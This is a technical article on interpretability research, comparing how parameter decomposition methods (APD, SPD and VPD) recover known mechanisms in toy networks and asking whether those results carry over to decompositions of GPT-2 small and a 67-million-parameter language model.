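# Do decomposition results from toy models carry over to language models?

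## Toy models, decomposition methods and the argument for transfer

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Even a small network is too complex to understand all at once, so researchers first split it into simpler parts that they can study more or less separately. The most obvious parts, such as single neurons or whole layers, tend to be poor choices because a neuron often does several unrelated jobs, and many neurons often share the same job. Decomposition methods therefore learn the parts by optimisation. Nobody knows the true parts of a language model, however, so researchers can't check a method's output against them.

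Researchers don't know a language model's inner workings well enough to check a decomposition method against them, so they usually test methods on toy models. A toy model is a very small network, trained on artificial data and built so that researchers know how it works beforehand or can work it out. They can then check whether a method recovers those workings. Whether passing this test is a reason to believe the method's results on language models depends on what the two kinds of network have in common.

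### Weights, activations and features

A network transforms a list of numbers step by step. At most steps it multiplies the list by a weight matrix, a grid of numbers that stays fixed after training. The lists passed between steps are called activations, and they change with every input. *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, the interpretability company Goodfire's account of its own research, compares activations to a program's runtime variables and weights to its source code.

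Language models are transformers, networks that split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a list of activations for each token's position. They alternate two kinds of layer. An attention layer moves information between positions. Its query and key matrices determine how much each position takes from each earlier one, and its value and output matrices determine what information is moved. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each position separately. One matrix maps the activations to a larger set of neurons, each neuron applies a simple non-linear function, and a second matrix maps the results back. The simplest such function is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero.

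A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, for example that the text is in French. Usually it takes the form of a direction in the activations. Networks appear to represent more features than they have dimensions, at the price of some interference between them, and researchers call this superposition. The toy model of superposition, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022, shows it on a very small scale. It computes

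$$\hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

and training pushes it to return its input $x$ unchanged. In the smallest version that the decomposition papers use, $x$ has five entries, most of them zero, and $W$ squeezes them into two dimensions before its transpose expands them again. Five directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles. Training can lay them out like the corners of a regular pentagon, where neighbouring directions overlap by cos 72°, about 0.31, so a feature that is on leaks into the outputs for its neighbours. The bias $b$ and the ReLU can clean up the leak as long as few features are on together.

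A mechanism is a part of a network's computation that the network uses on some inputs and not on others. This network uses each column of $W$ only when that column's feature is on, so the right decomposition of $W$ has five parts, one per column, even though the matrix has only two rows.

### Rebuilding activations, or splitting the weights

One family of methods works on activations. Its best-known member, the sparse autoencoder, is a wide network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations $a$ from a few active units:

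$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training minimises the reconstruction error $\lVert a-\hat{a}\rVert^2$ plus, in the classic version, a penalty $\lambda\sum_i |z_i|$ that keeps most units at zero. These units, called latents, usually far outnumber the dimensions of $a$, so each can specialise. Researchers then read the texts on which a latent is active and try to work out what it represents. A transcoder has the same architecture but learns to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, so it can stand in for the layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent contributes to the predicted outputs of several MLP layers.

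These methods have taught researchers a good deal about what networks represent. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) object that the stand-in has a different form from the original. A transcoder is wider than the layer it imitates and often uses different non-linear units, so it can carry out computations that the layer could not, and its internal structure may differ entirely from the network's. Their example is feature splitting, in which several narrower latents replace one general latent as the dictionary of latents grows, although the original network has not changed.

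Parameter decomposition, the other family of methods, splits the weights themselves. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of parts and identifies which parts the network needs for a given input. Any selection of parts is also a set of weights for the same architecture, so the decomposition cannot introduce a more powerful network. Unlike a transcoder, however, it relies on the strong assumption that a network's mechanisms add up to its weights, and training is not guaranteed to produce weights that can be divided this way.

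### Three demands on a component

A matrix can be a sum of other matrices in endlessly many ways, so a method needs some standard for the good ones. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed three demands when they introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), the earliest method of the family:

- Faithfulness: the components sum to the weights of the original network.
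- Minimality: as few components as possible reproduce the network's output on any one input.
- Simplicity: each component involves as little computational machinery as possible. In practice it should span few matrices and have low rank, the rank of a matrix being the number of independent directions it can write to.

Each requirement rules out a trivial decomposition. Treating the whole network as a single component is perfectly faithful and as minimal as possible, but not simple. A list of neurons is also faithful, but it is unnecessarily long, and many of the neurons have several unrelated roles. Without faithfulness, a set of small networks that imitated the original's outputs would qualify, even if they worked differently from the original inside.

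The three demands rest on the idea that a network stores many separate things and uses few of them at a time. Braun and colleagues give the example of a network with one mechanism for the knowledge that the sky is blue. That mechanism may involve neurons in several layers, but it is still a single direction in the space of all the weights. Changing the weights along that direction changes the output on text where the network uses this knowledge. On any other text, deleting the direction should make no difference. Braun and colleagues argue that components that meet all three demands can justifiably be called the network's mechanisms.

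APD was hard to use. Each component was as large as the whole network. The method used gradients to estimate how much each component mattered on an input, then kept only the $k$ highest-ranked. Gradients often poorly predict the effect of removing a component, and the results depended heavily on the choice of $k$.

### Causal importance and random masks

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) keeps the aims and replaces most of the machinery. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, split every weight matrix $W^l$ into rank-one pieces called subcomponents:

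$$W^l \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C} \vec{U}^l_c\,(\vec{V}^l_c)^\top$$

A subcomponent reads from one direction, $\vec{V}$, and writes to another, $\vec{U}$. Given incoming activations $a$, it computes a single number $h = \vec{V}\cdot a$, called its inner activation, and adds $h\,\vec{U}$ to the matrix's output. A matrix may have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. A mechanism that needs more than one rank or more than one matrix is a full component made up of several subcomponents, which must be grouped afterwards.

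The central quantity is a subcomponent's causal importance on an input $x$, $g^l_c(x)$, which measures from 0 to 1 how far the subcomponent resists ablation (being scaled down or removed). At 0, one can weaken it by any amount or remove it without changing the network's output; at 0.95, one can weaken it by up to 5%; at 1, it has to stay as it is. Measuring this directly for every subcomponent and input is infeasible, so a small auxiliary network for each subcomponent learns to predict it from the inner activation.

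To test the predictions, SPD draws a random number $r$ between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent and multiplies the subcomponent by a mask

$$m^l_c = g^l_c(x) + \bigl(1-g^l_c(x)\bigr)\,r^l_c$$

which always lies between $g$ and 1. An example makes this concrete. Take a matrix with three subcomponents whose inner activations on some input are 2, 0.1 and 0, so that the matrix's output is $2\vec{U}_1 + 0.1\vec{U}_2$. Let the predicted importances be 1, 0.2 and 0, and the random draws 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. The masks are then 1, 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, and 0.9, and the masked output is $2\vec{U}_1 + 0.06\vec{U}_2$. Only $0.04\vec{U}_2$ has gone missing, which may well make no difference by the end of the network. The third subcomponent could have had any mask at all, because it picks up nothing from this input. Now suppose the prediction for the first subcomponent had wrongly been 0. With the same draw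 its mask would be 0.3, its contribution would drop from $2\vec{U}_1$ to $0.6\vec{U}_1$, and the output would probably change. Training would then push the predicted importance back up.

Four losses turn this into an optimisation problem. The faithfulness loss compares the sum of the subcomponents with the original weights, where $N$ is the number of weights in the network:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{faith}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l}\sum_{i,j}\Bigl(W^l_{i,j} - \sum_{c} U^l_{i,c}V^l_{c,j}\Bigr)^2$$

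The stochastic reconstruction loss compares the output of the original network $f$ with its output under masked weights $W'$, averaged over $S$ random draws:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} D\bigl(f(x\,|\,W'(x,r^{(s)})),\; f(x\,|\,W)\bigr)$$

Here $D$ is a measure of how far apart two outputs are. For toy models it can be the mean squared error, and for language models the KL divergence, which measures the distance between two probability distributions over the next token. A single draw per training step turned out to be enough. A layerwise version, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{layer}}$, masks one matrix at a time and leaves the others intact, which gives a less noisy training signal. On these three losses alone, predicting an importance of 1 for everything would be a perfect solution, so the last loss charges for importance:

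$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{min}} = \sum_{l}\sum_{c} |g^l_c(x)|^p, \qquad p>0$$

and the total is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPD}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{faith}} + \beta_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}} + \beta_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{layer}} + \beta_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{min}}$$

No loss rewards simplicity, because the pieces have rank one from the start.

Random masks can catch errors that would be missed by deleting everything the auxiliary networks mark as unimportant. Suppose two subcomponents push the output in opposite directions by the same amount. Deleting both leaves the output unchanged, so a test that always deletes the whole set would pass both as unimportant, even though deleting just one would change the output. Random masks rarely weaken the two equally, so the output changes and reveals the error. As Christensen and Smith (2025) point out in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, random masks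 also leave a subcomponent with a predicted importance of 0 active to a random degree, so training can still correct it.

The coefficient $\beta_3$ sets how strongly the method favours decompositions with few active parts. According to Bushnaq and colleagues in the SPD paper, any value barely above zero would make the desired decomposition the best solution in an idealised case with noiseless training, unlimited numerical precision, and inactive mechanisms that have no effect on the output. Superposition breaks the last condition because inactive mechanisms still contribute small interference terms, so $\beta_3$ has to balance accuracy and sparsity.

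### The argument for transfer

Christensen and Smith wrote in November 2025 that parameter methods had succeeded on a wide range of toy models, but that nobody had yet bridged the gap to "real models". Someone who wants to cross it on the strength of the toy results needs three premises:

1. The method finds the known mechanisms of toy models.
2. Its success there did not depend on properties that language models lack.
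3. If the method failed on a language model, the failure would show in the measures available there.

These premises would imply that if a decomposition of a language model scores well on those measures, its parts are probably the model's real mechanisms.

The evidence that the methods find known mechanisms is fairly strong, and SPD recovered them up to a small error in every toy model its inventors tried. But not all of those mechanisms were known beforehand. In their toy model of compressed computation, a network that approximates more functions than it has neurons, the researchers were at first unsure what the true mechanisms of the output matrix were. APD and SPD gave different answers, and the researchers settled on SPD's, so for that matrix SPD helped define the ground truth it was tested against. Christensen and Smith likewise report that ground truth is hard to establish even for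 tiny transformers.

Most of the disagreement is about the premise of shared properties, and APD shows how that premise can fail. APD worked only when $k$, the number of active components, was about right. Researchers can work out the right number in a toy model from the way they generate the data, but they can't in a language model, so part of APD's success depended on information that would not be available for a language model. SPD removes this dependence by learning the importances. But at least in 2025, it still depended on researchers grouping subcomponents into full components by eye, which was easy because they already knew what the groups should be. The premise therefore has to be checked separately for each property, since removing one dependence can leave others.

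The most natural measure of a decomposition, how well it reconstructs the network's behaviour, is too lenient to expose every failure. Bushnaq et al. (2026) call good reconstruction necessary but not sufficient, and describe a decomposition that has a separate low-rank component for every training input. Each component gives the right output on its own input and is declared important only there. One last component, never used, makes the sum equal the original weights. This decomposition is perfectly faithful, reconstructs every training output exactly and needs only one component per input, but it is a lookup table that doesn't explain how the network works. It fails the requirement that unimportant components be removable in any combination, because a partly active component made up for one input would disturb the output on another. Whether researchers detect a failure therefore depends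 on how thoroughly they search those combinations. Other checks are indirect. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) decompose only the machinery behind chosen inputs. They could compare their results with ground truth on a toy model but had none for a transformer, so there they checked whether runs from different random starting points agreed. Agreement is reassuring, but two runs of a method with a systematic bias would also agree.

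People often conflate two claims. The first is that a method still runs on a language model and still produces sparse parts. This is an engineering result, and researchers can establish it without a toy model. Bushnaq and colleagues did so in 2026 by applying adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), a successor to SPD with added losses, to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition uses roughly 10,000 subcomponents, of which about 205 are active at each position. The accompanying forum post, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, describes the approach as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale", which is mainly a claim of this first kind.

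The other claim is that the toy successes are evidence that such parts are real mechanisms. This claim needs all three premises, and the lookup table shows that parts can be sparse and reconstruct the network well without being real mechanisms. In practice, the two claims are easily confused. Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, a short account of the VPD work, lists the desired properties (the parts sum to the network, are simple, are important as rarely as possible, and behave like the original) and concludes that if they hold, "we can be confident that we've found real, computational structure". If having these properties is what it means to be a mechanism, the conclusion follows by definition, and the toy models show only that the optimisation can reach a good solution. If the claim is instead that parts with these properties tend, as an empirical matter, to match the network's actual workings,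 somebody must have observed that match, and researchers have been able to do so in toy models. On this second, more interesting reading, nearly all the support comes from the toy models. That support also has to carry over from one method to another, since the method used on the language model was not SPD. Bushnaq and colleagues add in a footnote that one would first have to accept that networks beyond toy size have such mechanisms at all.

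The toy models in the SPD paper differ from the language models in several ways that could affect whether results transfer. The toy models have between 5 and 102 input features and at most three MLP layers, while VPD decomposed about 28 million weights in a language model. The toy features are active independently of one another and equally often, with a probability of 5 per cent in some models and 1 per cent in others. In real text, features are correlated and some are far more common than others. No toy feature is a special case of another, as "poodle" is of "dog". The toy models also have no attention layers and no word order, whereas a language model has to combine information across a sequence.

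## What the methods recovered in toy models

In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues tried SPD on seven small networks, four of which Braun and colleagues had already decomposed with APD. SPD decomposed the simplest networks almost exactly. The researchers were less sure what the correct decomposition was for the more complicated ones, and a later analysis casts doubt on whether those networks compute what they seem to compute.

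### Features in superposition

The correct decomposition is clearest in the toy model of superposition, where it has one part for each column of $W$. The researchers used the version with five features in two dimensions and a larger one with 40 features in ten. Each part keeps one column and has zeros elsewhere, so it has rank one. The parts sum to $W$, and when a single feature is on, replacing all of $W$ with that feature's part hardly changes the output. For these reasons, Braun and colleagues call the parts "reasonable candidates" for the network's true mechanisms.

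The argument relies on the same three requirements that the methods optimise for, so a good match mainly shows that the optimisation reaches the best solution. Even this is not trivial, because a standard way of splitting a matrix into rank-one pieces, singular value decomposition, would fail here. It returns at most as many pieces as the matrix's rank, so it would find at most two of them instead of five.

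Both papers measure the match with two scores. For each column $j$ of $W$, the direction score finds the part $P_c$ whose own column $j$ points most nearly the same way, and it averages the cosines of the angles over all $m$ features:

$$\text{MMCS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max_c\,\cos\bigl(P_{c,:,j},\,W_{:,j}\bigr)$$

MMCS, or mean max cosine similarity, is 1 when every column has a part pointing in exactly its direction. The length ratio is the average of the best-matching column's length divided by the true column's length, so a value below 1 means the parts are too short on average.

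| Toy model | Method | Direction score | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | APD | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | APD | 0.996 | 0.935 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 in 2, with an added identity matrix | SPD | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 in 10, with an added identity matrix | SPD | 1.000 | 1.031 |

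A decomposition could get a perfect 1 on both scores without splitting $W$ at all. SPD can't score well this way because each of its subcomponents is a rank-one matrix, whose columns all lie along one line, while the five columns of $W$ point in five directions. Surplus parts also don't affect the scores, so one has to look at the parts themselves. SPD started with 20 subcomponents on the smaller model. Five of them each learned one column of $W$, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing. Bushnaq and colleagues got the same result from different random starting points.

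APD found the right directions too, but its components were up to 11 per cent too short. Its simplicity penalty increases with the size of a component, which conflicts with the need to reproduce the output. SPD penalizes the predicted importances of its subcomponents, not their size. On the smaller model, APD worked only after Braun and colleagues changed how it estimated importance, and that change didn't help anywhere else. They suspect that five features in two dimensions interfere too much, and they had less trouble with larger toy models.

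### A layer that every input uses

The next test adds a matrix that does nothing. Bushnaq and colleagues inserted an identity matrix $I$ between the two uses of $W$, so that the network computes

$$\hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top I\,W x + b)$$

The correct decomposition of the smaller version has five subcomponents for $W$ and two for the identity matrix $I$. Every feature passes through $I$, so almost every input needs the whole matrix. Because $I$ has rank two, it takes two rank-one subcomponents to represent it.

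One might expect five pieces for $I$ as well, one for each feature's direction. Such a split exists. If $v_1,\dots,v_5$ are vectors of length 1 pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon, then

$$\tfrac{2}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} v_i v_i^\top = I$$

But when only feature 1 is on, the first piece contributes two fifths of $v_1$. The other four pieces contribute the remaining three fifths, because their directions all overlap with $v_1$. No piece can be left out, so this split needs five active pieces even though two would be enough. A transcoder doesn't have this limit because its latents don't have to sum to the original weights, which is why the test is relevant to feature splitting.

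SPD found the expected 5 + 2 subcomponents in the smaller version and 40 + 10 in the larger. The two subcomponents of $I$ have no individual meaning, because any two independent directions in the plane would work equally well. APD failed on this model. Bushnaq and colleagues don't identify a single cause, but APD's fixed number of active components is a plausible one, since the network combines a part used on every input with parts used on few inputs.

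### More functions than neurons

Braun and colleagues' compressed computation model has 100 inputs, few of them non-zero at a time, and 50 ReLU neurons. Training pushes each output towards $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$, and the network computes

$$\hat{y} = W_U W_E\,x + W_U W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}} W_E\,x)$$

The matrix $W_E$, which stays fixed during training, gives each input its own random direction in a 1,000-dimensional space. Its transpose, $W_U$, reads the outputs from the same directions. The first term is a residual connection, which carries the input past the neurons, so the neurons mainly have to supply the ReLU. The trained network handles all 100 functions about equally well by using several neurons for each. Its error is lower than that of the obvious solution, which gives each neuron one function and ignores the other 50.

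SPD split the input matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ into 100 subcomponents, one per input. To check them, Bushnaq and colleagues calculated each neuron's contribution to each function by multiplying how strongly input $i$ affects the neuron by how strongly the neuron affects output $i$. The contributions through each subcomponent closely matched those in the original network. When the researchers set one input to 0.75 and the others to zero, only the matching subcomponent of $W_{\text{in}}$ was important.

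The results for the output matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ were different. SPD split it into 50 subcomponents, many of which were important even when only one input was on, so the researchers interpreted them as a single block of rank 50. APD had instead produced about 100 parts, roughly one per function. Bushnaq and colleagues, all three of whom also worked on the APD paper, now think APD's result was wrong because $k$, the number of active components, was poorly chosen. They point out that SPD reproduces the network's computations more cleanly and that its result better fits a then-unpublished mathematical theory of such networks.

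The network's structure is another reason to treat $W_{\text{out}}$ as a single block. Suppose we split it by function instead, so that each part writes to one output. The neurons that serve input 42 also serve other functions, so when input 42 is on, the parts for those functions write small unwanted amounts to their own outputs. In the toy model of superposition, a ReLU would remove these amounts, but here no ReLU follows. The decomposition has to reproduce them, so it can't drop those parts and would need about 100 active parts where 50 are enough.

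APD also didn't fully separate the functions. When Braun and colleagues removed half of the components at random, the error rose only slightly if they spared the components for the inputs that were on, and a lot if they didn't. So most components had specialised, but some also partly computed a second function. Changing $k$ didn't solve this. With $k$ at 1.28, APD spread some functions over several components, and with $k$ at 1, the average number of inputs on at a time, more components took on two whole functions.

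### Functions spread over several layers

Two more networks do the same task with the neurons divided among several MLP layers. One has two layers of 25 neurons each, and the other has 102 inputs and three layers of 17 neurons each. Each function now uses neurons in every layer, so the right component for it should also span layers.

SPD's results on the two- and three-layer networks mostly match those for one layer. Each input has its own subcomponents in the input matrices, and the output matrices together form a single block, of rank 50 in the two-layer network and rank 51 in the three-layer one. APD had also handled two layers, but more of its components mixed two functions than in the one-layer case. The mixing disappeared when Braun and colleagues restricted APD to rank-one pieces in each layer, and SPD later built that restriction into its design. APD struggled with networks deeper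 than two layers.

In SPD's two-layer result, the subcomponents' neuron contributions tend to be slightly larger than those of the network itself. This skew doesn't appear with one layer or with three. Bushnaq and colleagues say they don't understand it and suggest that their training settings may have been poor. Results for the two-layer and three-layer networks also vary with the random seed, unlike those for the toy model of superposition. The effect is small, but it appeared as soon as the networks had a second layer, and language models have many layers.

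The SPD paper leaves out one of the toy models on which Braun and colleagues tested APD. They wrote the weights of this two-layer network by hand so that it approximates four wave-shaped functions, each with its own ten neurons and its own on-off switch among the inputs. Its mechanisms are known more securely than those of any other toy model because the researchers put them there. APD also had the most trouble with this network. Small changes in the settings led to very different results, and the decomposition that Braun and colleagues show is "cherry-picked" from many runs. Even in that decomposition, some weights ended up in the wrong component. They suspect that APD does badly on this network because it was not trained. If so, the failure matters little for language models, but SPD has not been tested on this network.

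### Whether the network really computes 100 functions

Researchers trained the compressed computation network instead of writing it by hand, so its mechanisms had to be inferred. A network computes in superposition when it computes more functions than it has neurons by relying on few of those functions being needed at once. Braun and colleagues suspected that their network depended less on sparse inputs than it would if it were doing this, which is partly why they called what it does "compressed computation" instead.

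Bhagat, Molas Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, followed up that suspicion. Their supervisor, Stefan Heimersheim, was also one of the main contributors to the APD paper. They started from what the residual connection leaves for the neurons to do. Subtracting the first term of the network's output from its target gives

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx, \qquad M = I - W_E^\top W_E$$

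If the 100 directions in $W_E$ were all at right angles, $M$ would be zero. But random directions in 1,000 dimensions overlap slightly, typically by about 0.03, so $M$ mixes a little of every input into the target for every other output. The neurons therefore have to both compute the ReLU functions and compensate for this mixing.

To find out which task the network does well, Bhagat and colleagues compared the network with the obvious solution, which computes 50 functions perfectly and ignores the other 50. For an input spread evenly between −1 and 1, ignoring its function gives an average squared error of 1/6, so ignoring half the functions gives an overall average of 1/12, or about 0.083. They then trained networks with mixing matrices of different sizes. With no mixing, the trained network did no better than the obvious solution. As they increased the mixing from zero, the error at first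 fell almost linearly. Random mixing matrices had the same effect.

Bhagat and colleagues tested whether mixing only helps training find a good solution that would also work without mixing. They trained a network with mixing, then continued its training on targets without any. The error immediately rose to at least the level of the obvious solution. So the network's advantage comes from the mixing, and there is no sign that it has found a clever way to compute 100 ReLUs with 50 neurons. How the network works remains partly unknown. Its neurons mostly read and write in the 50 directions in which $M$ has positive eigenvalues, and weights constructed from $M$ alone also beat the obvious solution, though by less than the trained weights do.

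These experiments concern the one-layer network, but the deeper ones have the same task and residual connection, so the same doubt applies to them. SPD's subcomponents still match the weights that act on each input. But because the 100 directions are linearly independent, one can write $W_{\text{in}}$ as a sum of 100 rank-one pieces that each read a single input, whatever the network has learned. Finding that split is therefore poor evidence that the network computes 100 separate functions, or that SPD could separate them if it did. Three of SPD's seven test networks were supposed to provide that evidence. A reader of the post suggested a loss that penalizes large errors more heavily. Researchers have since trained the network on the fourth power of the error, without the residual connection. This version does appear to share its neurons among all 100 functions, so it could serve as the test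 that the original was meant to be.

### What the researchers had to know in advance

SPD's result also depends on $\beta_3$, the coefficient that sets how strongly training favours few active subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues varied it on the one-layer network. When it was too low, several subcomponents of $W_{\text{in}}$ became important for the same input. When it was too high, the importances fell far below 1, the reconstruction got worse, and the block in $W_{\text{out}}$ split into roughly one piece per function, much like APD's decomposition. SPD can therefore produce either of the two conflicting decompositions of $W_{\text{out}}$, depending on $\beta_3$.

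If the coefficient $\beta_3$ is too high, the problem is easy to notice because reconstruction suffers. If it is too low, the network's output can still be correct, and the only sign is that more parts are active than necessary, which is hard to detect without knowing how many are needed. The chosen values ranged from 0.003 for the smallest toy model to 0.000005 for the three-layer network, but they aren't directly comparable because the researchers also changed the exponent in the penalty. Even so, they found the results much less sensitive to $\beta_3$ than to APD's $k$.

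They suggest several ways of choosing it that don't require a fully understood network. The decomposed network should perform almost as well as the original, and its error should be no larger than interference between features could plausibly cause. At least some importances should reach 1 on most inputs. Even a language model has a few known mechanisms to check, such as the embedding matrix, which should have one mechanism for each vocabulary token. Another option is to plant a known mechanism, such as an identity matrix between two layers, and see whether SPD recovers it.

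The researchers also chose how many subcomponents to give SPD. For the one-layer network they gave it exactly 100 per matrix, so it could not have found more than the expected 100 in $W_{\text{in}}$. This limit doesn't matter much, because the two- and three-layer runs started with 400 and 500 and still ended with one component per input, and SPD used only 50 of the 100 available in the one-layer network's $W_{\text{out}}$.

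Grouping relied more heavily on prior knowledge. The researchers grouped the subcomponents by hand. In the three-layer network, for example, they could match pieces from the three input matrices because they knew that each function belongs to one input. Braun and colleagues had earlier outlined a general rule, based on how many bits it takes to describe which parts are active. Naming one of $C$ parts takes $\log_2 C$ bits, and recording how strongly it acts takes another $\alpha$ bits. Grouping two rank-one parts saves one name whenever both are active, but wastes $\alpha$ bits whenever only one is. If both are active on a share $p$ of inputs and exactly one on a share $q$, grouping them shortens the description when

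$$p\,\log_2 C > q\,\alpha$$

In the toy models, parts that belong together are almost always active together, so $q$ is close to zero and nearly any value of $\alpha$ gives the same groups. If two parts of a language model are active together only half the time, the researchers' choice of $\alpha$ determines whether they count as one mechanism or two.

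## What had to change to decompose a whole language model

SPD reached language models in two steps. In November 2025, Christensen and Smith applied it to GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019, but only on two sentences. In May 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues published VPD, which they had used to decompose a smaller language model on a broad sample of text. Both groups had to change the method. Their changes are evidence about whether toy-model results carry over, because most of them address problems that work on toy models had not revealed.

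### Two sentences in GPT-2 small

Christensen and Smith trained the decomposition on only two sentences whose last word GPT-2 small predicts correctly, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". Each matrix started with 768 subcomponents, and after 20,000 training steps only 96 in the whole model were active on the two sentences. They describe this as a 99 per cent reduction in size. They don't compare the figure with other ways of shrinking a network, because an attention layer with no active query or key subcomponents still takes equal amounts from every position available to it.

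In the first MLP layer, two subcomponents were active only on the basketball sentence, at "obe" (the end of "Kobe") and "Bryant", and one was active only on the golf sentence, at "Woods". To test them, Christensen and Smith edited the original model:

$$W \leftarrow W - (\hat{u}^\top W \hat{v})\,\hat{u}\,\hat{v}^\top$$

Here $\hat{u}$ and $\hat{v}$ are the subcomponent's two directions, scaled to length 1, so the edit removes a rank-one slice of the matrix. Removing the slice for "Woods" made "golf" much less likely and hardly affected the other sentence. For Bryant, the largest drop came from removing the slices for both names. Christensen and Smith suspect that "Kobe" alone suggests basketball, whereas "Tiger" rarely suggests a person.

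Christensen and Smith also checked the edits on 100 factual sentences written by GPT-5, such as "The Titanic sank in 1912", and found unrelated facts largely unaffected. This shows that the edits don't do general damage. But only three of the 30 facts they print concern athletes, so the check shows little about how the edits affect facts about other golfers or basketball players. The edited model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for golf's most famous athlete, which Christensen and Smith take as a sign that they had removed only the link from athlete to sport. But that prompt doesn't contain "Woods", so the result would be the same if the subcomponent merely helped the model recognise the surname.

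Christensen and Smith conclude that some facts originate as early as the first MLP layer. Earlier work had placed such facts nearer the middle of the network, because editing works well there. When Christensen and Smith zeroed the whole MLP layer where editing works best, the model still predicted "basketball", so the fact can't be stored in that layer alone. They can't use the same test to confirm their conclusion about the first MLP layer, because zeroing that layer ruins the model altogether.

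### Unused parts as room for new computation

GPT-2 small needs only a small part of its weights to process two sentences, so training can rewrite the rest. The sparsest solution is a handful of rank-one pieces in the last layer that write "golf" straight into the output, with importances near zero everywhere else. This reproduces the output, but GPT-2 never contained the shortcut. The faithfulness loss constrains only the sum of the pieces, so it allows the shortcut if other pieces subtract what it adds. Random masks should expose some of these tricks by weakening the subtracting pieces. Even so, Christensen and Smith often found more active subcomponents in the last layer than it needed, which let the other layers stay sparse.

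The shortcut is a small version of the lookup table described earlier. The problem shrinks with more data, because a piece that writes "golf" causes errors on other sentences. Toy models largely avoid it because researchers can generate as much data as they like, so every feature appears many times.

To prevent shortcuts on two sentences, Christensen and Smith added partial losses. At each step they pick a random set $M$ of layers, replace only those with their decomposed versions $W'$, and leave the original weights everywhere else:

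$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{partial}} = D_{\text{KL}}\Bigl(f\bigl(x\,|\,\{W'^l\}_{l\in M},\{W^l\}_{l\notin M}\bigr),\; f(x\,|\,W)\Bigr)$$

If the last layer is outside $M$, the shortcut is absent and the earlier layers have to supply what the original last layer needs. If only the last layer is in $M$, the shortcut's output is added to what the original layers already provide. Christensen and Smith gave these losses 100 times the weight of the ordinary ones. They say this severely reduces the cheating, but they don't measure how much remains.

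In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues object that nobody who applied SPD had measured how much the output changes under the most damaging ablations of supposedly unimportant parts. This applies to their own toy results as much as to GPT-2. They also describe the GPT-2 work as covering a single layer and, elsewhere, parts of a model. That doesn't fit Christensen and Smith's account, in which the choice among layers depends on the partial losses and the 96 subcomponents are the total for the whole model.

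### The 67M model

For VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues trained their own language model on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text that includes web pages, books and computer code. This 67M model is an ordinary transformer with four layers. It has 768 activations per position, as GPT-2 small does, and reads up to 512 tokens at a time. Each attention layer has six heads, units that each determine which positions to take information from, and each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons. About 39 million of the 67 million parameters are in the embedding matrix, which converts the 50,277 possible tokens into activations and the final activations into predictions.

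The researchers left the embedding matrix out and decomposed the other 24 matrices, six in each layer:

| Matrix | Size | Subcomponents per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attention query | 768 × 768 | 512 |
| Attention key | 768 × 768 | 512 |
| Attention value | 768 × 768 | 1,024 |
| Attention output | 768 × 768 | 1,024 |
| MLP input | 768 × 3,072 | 3,072 |
| MLP output | 3,072 × 768 | 3,584 |
| All six | | 9,728 |

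The four layers have 38,912 subcomponents in total, about a quarter of which were still in use at the end of training. Training the decomposition took 400,000 steps and about 13 billion tokens, so it was unlikely to learn a shortcut that works for only one sentence. But VPD left out the embedding matrix, which ruled out one of the few checks against a known mechanism that Bushnaq and colleagues had suggested for language models.

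The researchers also decomposed a two-layer model of the same design, trained on SimpleStories, a collection of short stories in simple language. Its parts, and the maps of how they influence one another, were cleaner than those of the 67M model. This could be because the stories are a much narrower kind of text, because the model has half as many layers, or both. Results became messier after only a modest step towards realistic models, so extrapolating from even smaller networks is risky.

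### A remainder for every matrix

SPD's subcomponents sum only approximately to the original weights. VPD makes the sum exact by adding a remainder to each matrix:

$$\Delta^l = W^l - \sum_{c}\vec{U}^l_c\,(\vec{V}^l_c)^\top$$

A remainder can have any rank, so it could contain a complicated computation that no subcomponent describes. VPD therefore fixes the remainder's causal importance at 0. During training, the masks switch the remainder partly or wholly off, and the output has to stay the same. VPD also penalises its squared size, using the same formula as SPD's faithfulness loss.

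In the 67M model, some remainder is almost unavoidable because the query and key matrices have 512 subcomponents each, and 512 rank-one pieces can't add up to a matrix of rank 768. The subcomponents that matter cover even less: in the second layer, only 848 stayed in use across six matrices whose ranks could total 4,608. VPD treats the rest of those matrices, made up of unused subcomponents and remainders, as removable on practically any text. In the toy model of superposition, the parts that mattered summed to the weights by themselves. An exact sum is weaker evidence in the language model because much of it can consist of pieces that don't help explain the output.

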